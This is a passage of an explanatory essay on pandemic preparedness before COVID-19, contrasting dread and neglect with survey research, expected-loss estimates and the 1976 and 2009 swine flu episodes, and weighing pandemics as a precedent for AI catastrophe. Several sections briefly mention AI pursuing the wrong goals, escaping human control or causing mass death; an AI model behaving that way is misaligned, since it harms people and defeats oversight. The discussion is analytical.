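# Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19: a hazard both dreaded and neglected, and whether it is a precedent for AI catastrophe

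## What it means for a hazard to be dreaded and neglected

Pandemic preparedness consists of the plans, stocks of drugs and protective equipment, staff, laboratories and exercises that governments pay for before an outbreak begins. The response starts once people are falling ill. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. The Global Health Security Index, published that October, supported this view. It ranked the United Kingdom second of 195 countries, with 77.9 points out of 100, behind the United States with 83.5, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020). Britain ranked first for responding quickly to an epidemic and limiting its spread, according to Axios' *The U.K. was the most-prepared country for a pandemic — until it wasn't* (2020). By the time that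 article appeared in July, only the United States and Brazil had recorded more deaths from COVID-19 than Britain.

In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024), who chaired the statutory public inquiry, later rejected the belief and concluded that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the coronavirus pandemic. Yet officials had considered, written about and planned for an influenza pandemic for years.

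*Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's announcement of the Index, reported that no country was fully prepared. The average score was 40.2, and only 51.9 among high-income countries. Fewer than 5% of countries showed evidence of a requirement to test their emergency operations centres every year. Britain ranked second, but the organisers thought the field as a whole was poor. They also used only public information, which can show whether a country has a plan but is a poor guide to whether the plan will work.

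A government can worry about a hazard for years and still be unprepared when it arrives. People concerned about artificial intelligence have taken pandemics as a precedent, so how often this happens, and why, is now a question outside public health too.

### Pandemics, large and small

*The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* quotes the standard dictionary of epidemiology, which defines a pandemic as an epidemic that occurs worldwide or over a very wide area, crosses international boundaries and usually affects many people. The dictionary sets no threshold for any of these criteria. In *Pandemic COVID-19 Joins History’s Pandemic Legion*, Morens, Daszak and colleagues (2020) call "pandemic" a subjective popular term that was never a scientific one. Even the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health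 Organization (WHO), did not define the term when COVID-19 emerged. According to Think Global Health, amendments agreed in 2024 added a definition of a "pandemic emergency".

The loose definition of "pandemic" matters because it doesn't include severity. Morens and colleagues' table of pandemics includes both the Black Death and a 1981 outbreak of eye infections, for which it lists "few" deaths. Someone who hears that a pandemic is coming learns that a disease will spread widely, but very little about how many people it will kill.

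Influenza has caused most of the pandemics that planners had in mind. Morens and colleagues count at least 20 influenza pandemics in a little over a thousand years, with one every 32 years on average since 1700. *Global health 2050* counts at least four more between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, along with two global coronavirus outbreaks. The table lists four influenza pandemics and COVID-19, with figures from Hallett.

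| Years | Disease | Deaths worldwide | Deaths in the UK | Fatal share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1920 | "Spanish" influenza | 50 million | 228,000 | 2.5–10% |
| 1957–1959 | "Asian" influenza | 1.1 million | 5,000 | 0.017–0.1% |
| 1968–1970 | "Hong Kong" influenza | 2 million | 37,500 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 2009–2010 | Swine flu | 284,000 | 457 | 0.01–0.02% |
| 2019 onwards | COVID-19 | 22 million | 225,668 | 0.67–1.18% (of infections) |

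The death tolls in the table are all estimates, and some are rough. Laboratories and health ministries recorded 18,449 deaths from swine flu, about a fifteenth of the figure in the table. The 22 million for COVID-19 is an estimate of excess deaths, about three times the number that countries had reported to the WHO by March 2024. But the differences between the rows are larger than any of these uncertainties. The 1918 influenza killed more than 170 times as many people as swine flu, and together with COVID-19 it accounts for about 95% of the deaths in the table.

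A hazard with this profile carries a tail risk, meaning an event that is unlikely in any one year but so damaging that it accounts for much of the total expected harm. A pandemic could also be worse than COVID-19. The coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS killed roughly 10% and 35% of known cases in their early stages, though neither spread nearly as easily as COVID-19. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the British inquiry that COVID-19 was possibly "quite far from the top" of the scale of potential pandemics.

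### Measuring dread

Risk researchers measure dread with surveys. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or years later, how well science understands it, and whether personal skill can avert it. One scale, as worded in Fox-Glassman and Weber's *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), asks whether people have learned to live with a risk and can think about it "reasonably calmly", or whether they have great dread of it, "on the level of a gut reaction". Ratings on the nine scales tend to be correlated, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduces them to two. The dread dimension is high for hazards that people see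 as catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control. The "unknown" dimension is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood. *What makes risk acceptable?* repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013 and found nearly the same ranking of risks as in the 1970s, though dread had gained influence. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) found the same two dimensions among 382 people, using a list that included newer worries such as fake news. The dimensions were clear only in averaged ratings and had modest support in individual answers, which suggests that dread describes how a population sees a hazard better than how any one person feels about it.

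None of the 30 items in the original study was a disease, so the case for calling pandemics dreaded rests partly on their features. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)*, a review of studies of outbreaks that the WHO had declared international emergencies, argues that such an outbreak is likely to rank high on both dimensions. The infection is invisible, its origin is unclear, people fear contagion and presume that it kills, and at first there is no cure in sight. This is plausible, but it applies to an outbreak that has already begun. At other times, people may rate a pandemic as severe but seldom think about it. In *Behavioural intentions in response to an influenza pandemic*, only 5% of those surveyed were constantly scared that one would occur. People who seldom think about pandemics could still give them a high dread rating,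 because the scales record how people judge a hazard when a researcher asks about it, not how often they think about it otherwise.

Dread is also not proportional to the death toll. The Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 killed 11,310 people, far fewer than in any row of the table, but *Global health 2050* points out that diseases of this kind have caused widespread fear and economic disruption.

### Measuring neglect

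A hazard is neglected when people spend or do much less about it than its expected losses would justify, however much they say they fear it. Identifying neglect therefore requires an estimate of those losses. The best-known estimate for pandemics before COVID-19 is in *Pandemic risk* (2017), by the economists and health researchers Fan, Jamison and Summers. It uses a measure from insurance, the expected annual loss, which is calculated by multiplying the loss from a pandemic of each possible severity by the probability of such a pandemic in the coming year, then adding the results.

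In symbols, let *s* be the severity of a pandemic, in excess deaths per 10,000 people, and let *r*(*s*) be the probability that a pandemic worse than *s* strikes in a given year. If *r*(*s*) is 1%, a pandemic at least that bad comes once a century on average. The expected severity per year is the area under the curve:

E[*s*] = ∫₀^∞ *r*(*s*) d*s*

How much the most severe pandemics add to the total depends almost entirely on how fast the probability curve falls as severity rises. If it falls steeply, ordinary pandemics make up most of the total and the most severe ones add little. Fan and colleagues fitted a curve that falls slowly. Far out in its tail, doubling the severity cuts the yearly probability only to about two-fifths of its previous value, so a pandemic twice as severe still contributes about four-fifths as much to the total.

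They estimated the expected annual losses from pandemic influenza at 720,000 deaths and about $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income. Relative to income, the burden was heaviest in lower-middle-income countries (1.6%) and lightest in rich ones (0.3%). Severe pandemics contributed 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year and moderate ones 0.05, close to the split in the historical table. Almost no actual year matches the average, because pandemic influenza kills nobody in most years, and a finance minister who judges by experience will see a hazard that causes no losses.

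Only about $80 billion of the $500 billion is lost income, based on earlier studies. Most of the rest is a money value for lives, derived from research on what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. The authors acknowledge that this step is controversial and that their estimates of pandemic risk are "relatively crude". The model also covers only influenza, and the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. Leaving out other diseases makes the total too low, if anything. A reader who rejects the valuation of lives is still left with a large loss, about $80 billion a year.

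How much the world should spend on preparedness depends on how much loss the next dollar would prevent, not on the total expected loss. With an expected loss of $500 billion, a programme that costs $1 billion a year and lowers the loss by 1% would save $5 billion, and a world that declines to fund it is neglecting the hazard. If the same programme would lower the loss by only 0.1%, it would save $500 million, less than it costs, and declining it would be sensible. Claims of neglect therefore depend on an estimate of what preparedness achieves, which is harder to obtain than a budget figure.

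A disaster does not prove that the hazard was neglected. Two expert witnesses told the British inquiry that it would be unreasonable to expect the country to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on the scale of COVID-19. Hallett agreed, and added that false alarms have their own costs, which may be out of proportion to those of a real epidemic. A failure to pay for cheap measures is better evidence of neglect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in 2019 that most countries had set aside no money in their national budgets to fill the gaps in their preparedness.

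Researchers measure dread by surveying people and neglect by examining budgets. A hazard can score high on both, so the level of public fear cannot be inferred from the state of the stockpiles, or vice versa.

### The comparison with AI

People often cite risk-perception research as evidence that the public overestimates new and dreaded hazards. The classic evidence concerns nuclear power. In *Rating the Risks*, an early study, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in the coming year. Nieman Reports' guide *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* takes a similar view, using dread to explain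 "our excessive fear" of carcinogens and uncertainty to explain widespread fear of new technologies. The argument extends easily to AI, which is new, uncertain and hard to understand. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) already applies the rating method to AI, comparing how the general public and academic AI specialists weigh its risks and benefits.

Pandemics do not fit this lesson well. The experts in *Rating the Risks* judged an activity's risk almost entirely by how many people it killed in a year, while lay people also considered its potential for disaster. The experts' method works well for bicycles or surgery, but anyone who had applied it to pandemics in 2019, using deaths from a typical recent year, would have ranked them near the bottom of the list. This does not show that the respondents who expected 100,000 deaths from reactors were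 right. But when most of the expected harm comes from rare, extreme events, a gap between public fear and annual deaths is weak evidence that the fear is exaggerated.

The comparison with AI became prominent in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the danger of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Unlike with nuclear power in the 1970s, many of the people who were alarmed were experts. In the following sections, "AI catastrophe" means harm from AI systems on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with extinction as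 the extreme case.

The statement claims only that the risks deserve similar priority. The argument from precedent appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, says that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that institutions should be in place before AI risks catch people off guard. Surveys could test his claim about the public. Past pandemics also allow at least a crude estimate of how often they occur, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe, so any claim that societies are neglecting it has to rest on a judgement of its probability that cannot be based on past cases.

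Writers draw different lessons from the pandemic record. Some conclude that societies neglect catastrophes they have been warned about, and that warnings about AI will likewise fail to produce enough preparation. Others hold that fear of pandemics was often exaggerated, and that the mistake to avoid with AI is overreaction. Dread and neglect may also go together, with fear driving bursts of attention and spending that fade before they build anything lasting.

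## The view that societies neglect catastrophes they have been warned about

The case for this view begins with repeated public warnings in the five years before COVID-19. The danger was already known by then, since President George W. Bush had launched a plan for pandemic influenza in 2005. In March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Bill Gates told the TED conference that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the coming decades, it would probably be a virus rather than a war. Gates (2015), in *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, asked for better health systems in poor countries, a reserve of trained medical workers to deploy alongside the military, simulated outbreaks ("germ games") and more research on vaccines and diagnostics. He said he had no exact budget for this, but was "quite sure it's very modest compared to the potential harm".

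In January 2016, an international commission with the US National Academy of Medicine as its secretariat published *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security*, which called for an extra $4.5 billion a year, or about 65 cents for each person in the world. Up to $3.4 billion would bring national health systems up to standard, $1 billion would pay for research, and the rest would go to a WHO emergency centre and two emergency funds. By their own assessments, 67% of the WHO's member states were failing to meet the International Health Regulations. The commission wanted full compliance by 2020 and set deadlines for most of its other recommendations, many of them at the end of 2016. Three other commissions also reviewed the Ebola response, and Gostin's *Toward a Common Secure Future* found that all four gave consistent advice.

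Two more warnings came just before the outbreak. On 18 September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the WHO and the World Bank, published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*. The board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy, and it asked for seven actions, with progress due by September 2020. In November a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, issued *Ending the Cycle of Crisis and Complacency in U.S. Global Health Security*. The commission included six members of Congress, and its first recommendation was to restore leadership on health security at the White House's National Security Council. According to Defense One's *We Were Warned*, the Council had closed its pandemic unit in 2018 and moved some of the remnants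 to other offices. CSIS's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure* puts the cost of the commission's whole package at $905 million above existing funding, about $500 million of it a one-off.

The best evidence of neglect in these documents is how much they repeat each other. In 2016 the commission wanted a $100 million emergency fund at the WHO by the end of the year, and wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to consider pandemic preparedness when reviewing national economies. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board was still asking for steady money for the fund and for the same change at the IMF. The board reviewed earlier panels' advice and found that governments and agencies had acted on many of the recommendations poorly or not at all. They had acted on some, and Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) lists several reforms after Ebola,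 including a new international coalition to fund vaccines for epidemic diseases, which started work in 2017.

Several of the warnings were not independent of each other, so together they carry less weight than their number suggests. Gates's foundation helped pay for both of the 2019 reports and for the research by Fan, Jamison and Summers on pandemic losses, and the 2016 commission cited Gates. These links don't make any of the warnings wrong. But US officials also had a separate source in their own intelligence agencies. According to Defense One, the agencies warned of pandemic influenza in every annual threat assessment from 2013 to 2019.

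### The expected-loss argument

A sincere warning doesn't necessarily justify more spending, so the more serious argument that societies neglected pandemics compares the cost of preparing with the expected annual loss. Fan and colleagues put that loss at about $500 billion, and the 2016 commission recommended spending $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. That spending would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by just 0.9%.

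The commission used its own estimate instead of the $500 billion figure. The estimate came from *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics*, in which El Turabi and Saynisch (2016) counted only lost income. They assumed a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, because the twentieth century had three. They drew the cost of each simulated pandemic from a distribution fitted to those three, which had cost between 0.7% and 4.8% of world output. Across 10,000 simulated centuries, the average loss was a little over $60 billion a year, with a 10% chance that a century would average more than $120 billion a year. The World Bank had estimated $30 billion.

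| What the estimate counts | Yearly loss | Multiple of $4.5 billion | Cut in losses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income (World Bank) | $30 billion | 7 | 15% |
| Lost income (2016 commission) | $60 billion | 13 | 7.5% |
| Lost income (earlier studies that Fan, Jamison and Summers used) | $80 billion | 18 | 5.6% |
| Lost income and lives (Fan, Jamison and Summers) | $500 billion | 111 | 0.9% |

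Most of the gap between the first row and the last comes from putting a price on deaths. *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016), the working paper behind the estimate, values a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying at 0.7% of a year's average income in the poorest countries, rising to 1.6% in the richest, so a death in a rich country counts for about as much as a hundred deaths in a low-income one. Rich countries would suffer 4% of the expected deaths but lose about $180 billion a year, more than a third of the total monetary loss. Many people will find this way of valuing lives objectionable. But it gives rich countries a reason to pay for other countries' laboratories, since their own expected loss is 40 times the cost of the whole programme.

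The estimate also depends heavily on very bad pandemics. About 95% of the expected cost comes from pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people, and Fan and colleagues gave such a pandemic a 1.6% chance of striking in any year, or once every 63 years. At that rate, about five would be expected between 1700 and 2015, but their own table of pandemics since 1700 contains only one, in 1918. But the 1918 pandemic was much worse than the average severe pandemic in their model. It killed between 110 and 270 of every 10,000 people alive, an average of 0.35 to 0.86 deaths per 10,000 a year over those 315 years. Their figure of 0.93 is on the high side, especially as modern medicine would save many of the people who died in 1918, but it is not wildly out of line with history.

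The shape of the probability curve matters even more for the most extreme pandemics. A firm that models catastrophes for insurers expects a pandemic that kills perhaps 100 million people about once in 1,000 years. The slowly falling curve that Fan and colleagues chose gives once in 875 years. An exponential curve, which falls much faster, gives once in 27 million years, although the two curves give roughly the same frequency for a pandemic like that of 1918. The historical record alone is too short to show which curve is right.

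None of this justifies a government's refusal to spend the money, because even the lowest estimate in the table is nearly seven times the proposed cost. The argument is more open to challenge on how much the money would achieve. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. A fifth of the $500 billion estimate is $100 billion, or 22 times the commission's $4.5 billion budget. A fifth of the $30 billion estimate is $6 billion, which still exceeds that budget.

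But preventing a fifth of pandemics might not prevent a fifth of the losses, because better laboratories and clinics might stop mostly the milder ones. In Fan and colleagues' figures, milder pandemics make up more than half of all pandemics but together cost only about $40 billion a year. If the programme prevented only milder ones, it would save about $15 billion a year, which is much less than $100 billion but still three times the programme's cost.

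The 20% is little more than an informed guess, and COVID-19 gave reasons to doubt it. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* mentions research that found no association between traditional measures of preparedness and how countries fared. Proposed spending also rose after COVID-19. A panel convened by the WHO proposed an extra $10 billion a year, and a panel for the G20 proposed $15 billion a year in aid alone, plus another 1% of GDP from national governments for health. Someone who thinks the money would have bought plans and preparedness scores that had no effect on an outbreak can accept every loss estimate in the table and still deny that governments neglected the hazard.

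The commissioners answered this kind of doubt in the National Academy of Medicine report. They argued that spending too little is the worse error because it leaves the world open to disaster, whereas any excess would still buy clinics and laboratories that help against tuberculosis and malaria. The claim about disaster repeats the expected-loss argument. The claim about clinics and laboratories is weaker than it looks, since a government could spend the same money on tuberculosis and malaria directly.

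Spending on pandemics looks smaller still when compared with other budgets. Defense One cites a 2016 calculation that the US government spent at least $100 billion a year on counterterrorism and $1 billion on programmes for pandemics and emerging diseases. That ratio of 100 to 1 would fall to about 8 to 1 if one counted all federal health-security programmes, for which *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a figure of almost $13 billion in 2017. The commission instead used a rule that makes the world's 27 largest banks better able to absorb losses. The rule had direct costs of $17 billion, nearly four times what the commission wanted for pandemics.

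These figures also show that governments spend heavily to guard against some rare disasters, including bank collapses and nuclear war. Eric Toner, who helped to run pandemic simulations at Johns Hopkins University, told Defense One that pandemics often seem "like a remote possibility" to politicians who plan around their terms of office. That may be true, but states spend heavily to deter a nuclear exchange between great powers, which has never happened. The pandemic record is therefore poor evidence that societies neglect catastrophes in general, though it is better evidence that they neglected this one. Anyone who applies it to AI needs some reason to think that AI will be treated like pandemics rather than like nuclear war.

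### The lesson for AI

Some AI researchers expect a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than suddenly. Paul Christiano, who expects one, defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff might be safer because people would have time to notice problems and fix them. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, divided this possible advantage into three parts and argued that all three were present with COVID-19 but helped little.

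Krakovna concluded from the response to COVID-19 that unless institutions improve, a slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one, though she called the argument "fairly speculative". She pointed to problems with learning from experience, acting on warning signs and reaching a consensus. Governments had dealt with SARS, but the lessons didn't carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. More advanced AI might likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make old remedies ineffective. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments then had at least a month while the disease spread in China, yet most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. As late as March 2020 people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", and those who wanted early action looked as if they were panicking.

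Her second point is the strongest. Masks are cheap, the danger was familiar, and the failure did not depend on any surprising fact about the virus. If governments would not take easy precautions against a well-understood hazard, they are unlikely to do more about one that many experts dispute.

Commenters on the post found several differences between the two cases. One thought that the pandemic had created problems with no recent precedent, such as broken supply chains, whereas the underlying reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals would stay much the same as the systems grew stronger. After others pointed out that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, he conceded that this difference did not account for the failure. His other two points held up better. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a problem that develops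 over years. Researchers can also try to prevent a dangerous AI system from ever being built, whereas nobody can hope to prevent all new diseases.

Another commenter thought that COVID-19 looked more like a fast takeoff, because it appeared suddenly, while AI in a slow takeoff would be as visible as cars. Krakovna replied that the response during 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, while the state of readiness before 2020 resembled a slow one. She also doubted that visible AI would settle the argument, because even if every home had a robot, some people would point out that theirs wasn't trying to take over the world. She said she was not very confident in the analogy.

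When Krakovna revisited the post after the Omicron variant appeared, she largely stood by it and added new examples. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant so as not to "cancel Christmas", and several countries had banned travel after Omicron was already spreading inside their borders. But governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that governments improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. She also hoped that limited AI disasters might serve as practice, which is the idea behind talk of "warning shots".

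*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a post from June 2020, agrees that preparation was dreadful but finds that many forecasts made that spring were too pessimistic. One well-known contributor to the same forum had predicted 190 to 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Lockdowns across Europe cut the average number of people each patient infected to between 0.6 and 0.8, low enough for the outbreak to shrink. The author's explanation is that people and governments plan badly for danger but react strongly once it arrives, which helps prevent the worst outcomes.

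If that is right, the pandemic is better evidence that societies will neglect a catastrophe beforehand than that they will be helpless once it arrives. How reassuring this is about AI depends on how the harm would arrive. People could slow COVID-19 because they could watch case counts rise and fall over months and adjust their behavior. Such adjustments would do little against an AI catastrophe that gave no similar signal, or that people could no longer reverse by the time they saw it.

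The later post *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* tries to draw lessons from the whole pandemic. It advises people to expect the median outcome of a crisis, which means giving little weight to the possibility of a ban on advanced AI or any other feat of competent government, and also less weight to extinction. On this view, the public would argue over misinformation, society would make do with patchy solutions, and AI would stay in use even after it had killed millions, much as people came to live with the virus.

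A commenter asked what happens if the median outcome is that everyone dies. Planning by the median also fails for pandemics. Influenza pandemics kill nobody in the median year, so a planner who went by the median would not prepare for them.

### How the other warnings fared

Critics of the neglect view object that people remember the warnings that came true. If experts are always predicting one disaster or another, some of them will turn out to be right, so a list of ignored warnings compiled after a disaster is weak evidence that ignoring them was a mistake.

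*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a 2017 book by former National Security Council officials Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy, allows a rough test because it listed unresolved warnings before COVID-19. The book first looks at experts who foresaw disasters and were ignored. Its examples include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Great Recession, according to a description from Open Road Media. It then turns to experts whose warnings were still unresolved, which according to Mal Warwick on Books included a killer pandemic, a sudden large rise in sea level, a devastating meteor strike and runaway artificial intelligence. InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* adds nuclear winter, the cold and famine that might follow a nuclear war. The pandemic arrived within three years, which could make AI seem likely to be next.

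The book's historical half cannot support that step. All seven of its case studies concern "accurate visions of looming disasters", according to Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017). Big Think explains that Clarke and Eddy found the people behind these warnings by searching history, then built their method for recognising good warnings from what those people had in common. Even if all seven were respected experts with solid data whose colleagues dismissed them, another 70 experts who fit that description might have been wrong. We can't tell, because Clarke and Eddy built the method without examining failed warnings. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) similarly complains that the pair seem better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate but never convincingly explain how they do it.

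The open warnings are a fairer sample. Of the five catastrophes named above, only the pandemic had happened by late 2026, which is an unimpressive record for a list of predictions. There had been no devastating meteor strike, nuclear winter or sudden large rise in sea level. AI had become vastly more capable since 2017, but it had not escaped human control or killed people on the scale of a pandemic.

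The record since 2017 is also nearly useless as a test of whether the warnings deserved attention. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has about a 99% chance of not happening in nine years, and could still be well worth guarding against. The nuclear winter warning was only about what would follow a war. The pandemic warning's success is also weaker evidence than it seems. At the 3% yearly rate that the 2016 commission assumed, the chance of a pandemic in those nine years was roughly one in four.

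The hindsight objection defeats the version of the neglect view that relies on the accuracy of past warnings, but not the version based on expected loss. Fan, Jamison and Summers published their figures before COVID-19, and the case for spending $4.5 billion a year would have been just as good if the virus had never reached humans. Governments need a way to rank warnings before they know which will prove correct. Clarke and Eddy didn't supply one, which somewhat surprised the reviewer for NDU Press (2017), since both had worked where such choices are made. The reviewer observed that senior officials spend so much time on hostile states that they have little left for pandemics, asteroids or dangerous technologies.

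## The view that fear of pandemics was often exaggerated

Twice before COVID-19, governments did roughly what people worried about pandemics wanted. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a new influenza virus, and in 2009 many rich countries bought vaccine and antiviral drugs in bulk. No pandemic came in 1976, and the one in 2009 was mild. People who think that societies exaggerate catastrophes can cite these two cases. They accept that pandemics sometimes kill millions, but argue that officials focus on the worst case until they treat it as the likely one, and then take precautions that waste money, sometimes injure people and make the public less willing to listen next time.

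### The American swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with what looked like ordinary flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four cases, including his, as swine flu, the type that experts then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the next health secretary, explains why this worried the CDC. The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. Many specialists also believed, on scanty evidence, that a new pandemic was due by about 1979. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*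 (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer, who was director of the CDC, and Millar both helped to lead the vaccination programme.

The CDC had to decide quickly. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not resume production for months. On 10 March an advisory committee backed mass vaccination, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. Three days later Sencer sent the health secretary a memo with four options and recommended offering vaccine to everyone. He argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines, and Congress provided $135 million.

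The manufacturers then refused to release any vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. Congress showed little urgency until August, when an unexplained disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days it seemed possible that this was swine flu, until laboratories ruled that out. Congress still passed the liability law within a week, and vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died suddenly after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination, then resumed or prepared to resume it once tests cleared the vaccine.

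By mid-December the programme had vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign had reached in a single season. Over the same months, investigators found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme. Mass vaccination never resumed. The CDC's data suggested that the vaccine had raised the risk of the syndrome elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths, of which perhaps a tenth would have happened anyway. Because there was no pandemic, the vaccinations had no benefit to offset this harm.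 Two months after the suspension, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer.

Neustadt and Fineberg criticised how officials decided what to do about Fort Dix, but did not conclude that they should have ignored it. They listed seven faults, including overconfidence in "theories spun from meagre evidence". In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, they argue that Sencer's memo treated two decisions as one. The need for roosters to fertilise the eggs used in vaccine production forced an early decision about making vaccine, but nothing forced an early decision about injecting it into 200 million people. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak of some agreed size. Officials had also refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, and were proud of refusing. Because his advisers told him only that a pandemic was possible, Ford had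 no grounds for changing course as the months passed without one.

Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but defend it on the principle that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also recall the fear that the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise a campaign against it. That fear had some basis. Even with six months to prepare, the programme reached fewer than a fifth of Americans in ten weeks, although more would surely have come forward if people had been dying. Waiting would therefore have carried a risk, but by August nobody in the world had found a case for six months, so that risk looked small.

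### The 2009 pandemic

In the spring of 2009 a different swine flu virus spread from Mexico, and in June the WHO declared a pandemic. In July British officials published a worst-case planning figure of 65,000 deaths, which they cut to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. The official British toll was 457, and Hallett notes that the pandemic had a much smaller impact than a typical flu season. The July figure was about 140 times the official toll. It was not a forecast, but the public heard it from officials in the middle of an outbreak.

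France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for about 65 million people, assuming each person would need two. One dose turned out to be enough for most people, and fewer than one in ten got vaccinated. In January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister, had to defend the purchase before inquiries in both houses of parliament and was mocked for it. She lost the health ministry that November, though she stayed in the cabinet. Her reputation recovered in 2020, when France ran short of masks.

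Governments had also built up large stocks of antiviral drugs. Britain spent £424 million on one, oseltamivir (Tamiflu), between 2006 and 2013. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, found that in trials the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day. It found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital. But other researchers, using hospital records, found fewer deaths among patients who took such drugs.

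The sharpest official criticism came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body. In June 2010 it endorsed a report in which Paul Flynn, a British MP, accused the WHO and national governments of wasting large sums of public money and causing unjustified fear. Flynn particularly objected that the WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, so outsiders could not check their links to drug companies. Wolfgang Wodarg, the German politician who had pressed for the investigation, called the episode a false pandemic.

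The WHO's own review committee reported in 2011. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had also helped to write the review of the 1976 programme, another apparent overreaction. The committee criticised the secrecy and the lack of any proper measure of severity, but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. It also concluded that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic, and Fineberg called for more preparation.

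The critics of 2010 also used a death toll that was much too low. They had only the count of laboratory-confirmed deaths, a small fraction of the later estimate, in which most of the victims were under 65. Even by that estimate, the pandemic was mild by historical standards. The critics were right that officials had communicated the danger badly, and they had a good case about the secrecy. It is harder to say whether governments bought too much vaccine, because they had to order it before anyone knew how severe the virus would be.

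### The wager between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written two books on the decline of violence, poverty and disease, bet against him in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

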